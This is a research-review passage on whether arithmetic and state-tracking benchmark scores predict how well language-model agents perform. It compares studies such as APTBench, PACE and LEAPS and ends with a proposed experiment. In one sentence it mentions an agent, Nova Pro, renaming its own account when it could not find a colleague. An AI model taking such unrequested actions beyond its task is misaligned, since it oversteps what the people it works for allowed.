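Arithmetic scores may be a poor way to rank models as agents. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5, on general tests and agent tests. The general tests included GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and tests of knowledge and coding. The agent tests covered software repair, terminal work and customer service. Most of the correlations between general and agent scores were weak and negative. For example, GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92, yet all three did about equally well at repairing software.

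This is weaker evidence against arithmetic as a predictor than it seems. Qin and colleagues took the general scores from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and the agent scores from the finished versions. That training could easily change how the models rank. The scores came from developers' own reports, which had gaps, so some comparisons cover fewer than twelve models. Most of the GSM8K scores were also between 80 and 90, too close together to rank the models well.

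With only twelve models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.57. Such figures can also change sharply as models are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between one agent-safety score and a test of general knowledge fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

Short tests can rank agents when researchers choose the questions for that purpose. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) searched nearly 60,000 questions from 19 non-agent benchmarks for about 100 on which models' scores best matched their scores on an agent benchmark. They then used those questions to predict the agent benchmark score of a model left out of the fitting. Across 14 models and four agent benchmarks, the predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average and correctly ranked pairs of models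 about 85% of the time. Unlike Qin and colleagues, they used the same version of each model for the short test and the agent benchmark. But the questions cover many skills, including planning, coding and tool use, so the result doesn't show that arithmetic questions alone would predict agent scores.

### The trouble with general ability

Scores on almost any two tests correlate to some degree, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on most. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Correlations are higher when the models span several years because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

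A very high correlation with a state-tracking test doesn't show that a task depends on state tracking. In Guo and colleagues' results, the published scores of the twelve models with and without the solver have a rank correlation of 0.95, even though a model with the solver doesn't have to track the list and only needs to pass the problem and the answer along correctly.

Guo and colleagues tested four models on both chained arithmetic and realistic tasks. From worst to best, the order on every task was GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The same caution applies here, because the matching order could simply reflect how good each model is at reasoning in general.

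Some evidence suggests that models have an agent ability separate from their mathematical ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general factor accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, only borderline significant factor is positive for agent benchmarks such as TheAgentCompany and negative for the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Older Claude models score high on this second factor and GPT-5 scores low. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports a similar split. It tests whether models can learn how an unfamiliar environment works, and models' scores on this test had a rank correlation of 0.89 with their scores on software repair but only 0.26 with their scores on the AIME mathematics competition.

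Models that are good at mathematics problems are not always good agents, and some weaker at mathematics are strong agents. According to *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), GLM-4.7 scored very well on ordinary mathematics problems but did poorly on the skills needed to do mathematics as an agent. Its predecessor, GLM-4.5, was weak on school word problems but strong as an agent in Qin and colleagues' comparison.

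Competition mathematics differs from exact calculation, though, and tests of state tracking might rank agents better. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on inputs of about 96,000 tokens, with instructions not to use code. In one task, the model follows balls hidden under cups as the cups change places. In others, it tracks piles of coins, the contents of code files after many revisions, or several parallel machine-learning projects. Scores on most of these tasks correlated fairly well with each other, but scores on the cup task correlated little with anything.

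The cup task is the closest to Guo and colleagues' number swaps, so this result counts against exact tracking as a general predictor. However, leading models often did no better on it than a simple guessing strategy, and a test that nearly every model fails is a poor way to rank them. None of the tasks in Yen and colleagues' benchmark is a complete agent run, so the correlations don't directly show whether difficulty with arithmetic predicts how agents fail.

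*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on agent tasks. Their scores on long-document tests were only weakly related to their agent scores, and hardly related at all for coding and tool use. But the researchers correlated the "absolute performance differences" between pairs of models. If "absolute" means that only the size of each difference was used, the correlations don't reflect which model in each pair did better.

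### What an arithmetic test leaves out

Arithmetic tests usually supply the plan or use one the model already knows, but nearly half of the agents' first mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' data were bad plans or false assumptions. For example, a perfect score on running sums would not have shown that Nova Pro was liable to rename its own account when it couldn't find a colleague.

Guo and colleagues' task is a little closer to agent work because the model has to find the swaps itself. In 21% of the failures they analyzed, the model declared success too early, and in 11% it got stuck in a loop. Both errors became more common on deeper problems. They resemble the mistakes of real agents, but they make it harder to tell how much of the decline comes from losing track of the list.

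Arithmetic may also give a misleading idea of what happens after a mistake. In the swapping task, a step was wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after a wrong one. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, the rates were 3.0% and 40.4%. The similar rates after a correct step are probably a coincidence, since one step is a swap and the other might be an edit to a program. The agents' mistakes clustered much more, although differences in difficulty between agent tasks probably explain some of that clustering.

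### A study that could settle it

Researchers would need agent tasks of the same length that differ in how much their steps depend on each other. Suppose an agent has to make 40 changes to a software project, and the harness reveals each instruction only after the agent has submitted the previous change. The agent then needs at least 40 turns and can't write one script for everything.

In an independent version of the task, each instruction would contain every value the agent needs, while in a dependent version, one of those values would have to come from the agent's own previous change. Both versions would have the same kinds of change, amount of text and minimum number of turns. Running each with 10, 20, 40 and 80 changes would show how dependence alters the effect of task length. Wang and colleagues' HORIZON benchmark already varies length deliberately, so the study would mainly have to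 add the control for dependence.

Wrong values would carry forward in the dependent version, so the researchers should also score each change on its own, as turn accuracy does in the running-sum test. A drop in that score would mean dependence makes new mistakes more likely.

The same models would then take two arithmetic tests: multiplication without written steps, and a running sum with written steps. Every model should use the same harness, because the interface and resources around a model affect its results, as *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) documents for software agents. The models should also come from a short period, so that the comparison isn't mainly between old and new ones.

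The next step is to remove the effect of general ability. Suppose that arithmetic scores and success on the dependent version each have a correlation of 0.7 with a set of unrelated tests. If general ability were their only link, they would still correlate with each other at 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). A partial correlation subtracts this shared part:

- Partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) ÷ √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

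Here r₁ is the correlation between arithmetic and dependent tasks, r₂ between arithmetic and general ability, and r₃ between dependent tasks and general ability. If r₁ is 0.6 and the other two are 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.11 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.22, so most of the apparent link would come from general ability. The analysis should also control for success on the independent version, since the question is whether arithmetic predicts the extra harm from dependence.

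The study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5, with one control. For a partial correlation of 0.3, it would need about 86, which may be more than the number of comparable models available at any one time.

An experiment on a single open model could test for a common cause without such a large sample. Researchers could train one copy to multiply using the disappearing steps that worked for Bai and colleagues, another on running sums, and a third on the same amount of unrelated text. All three would attempt both versions of the 40 changes. If the failures have a common cause, the copies trained on arithmetic should lose less than the third copy when the changes depend on each other. If they get much better at arithmetic but lose just as much, a common cause is unlikely, even if arithmetic scores rank models well.
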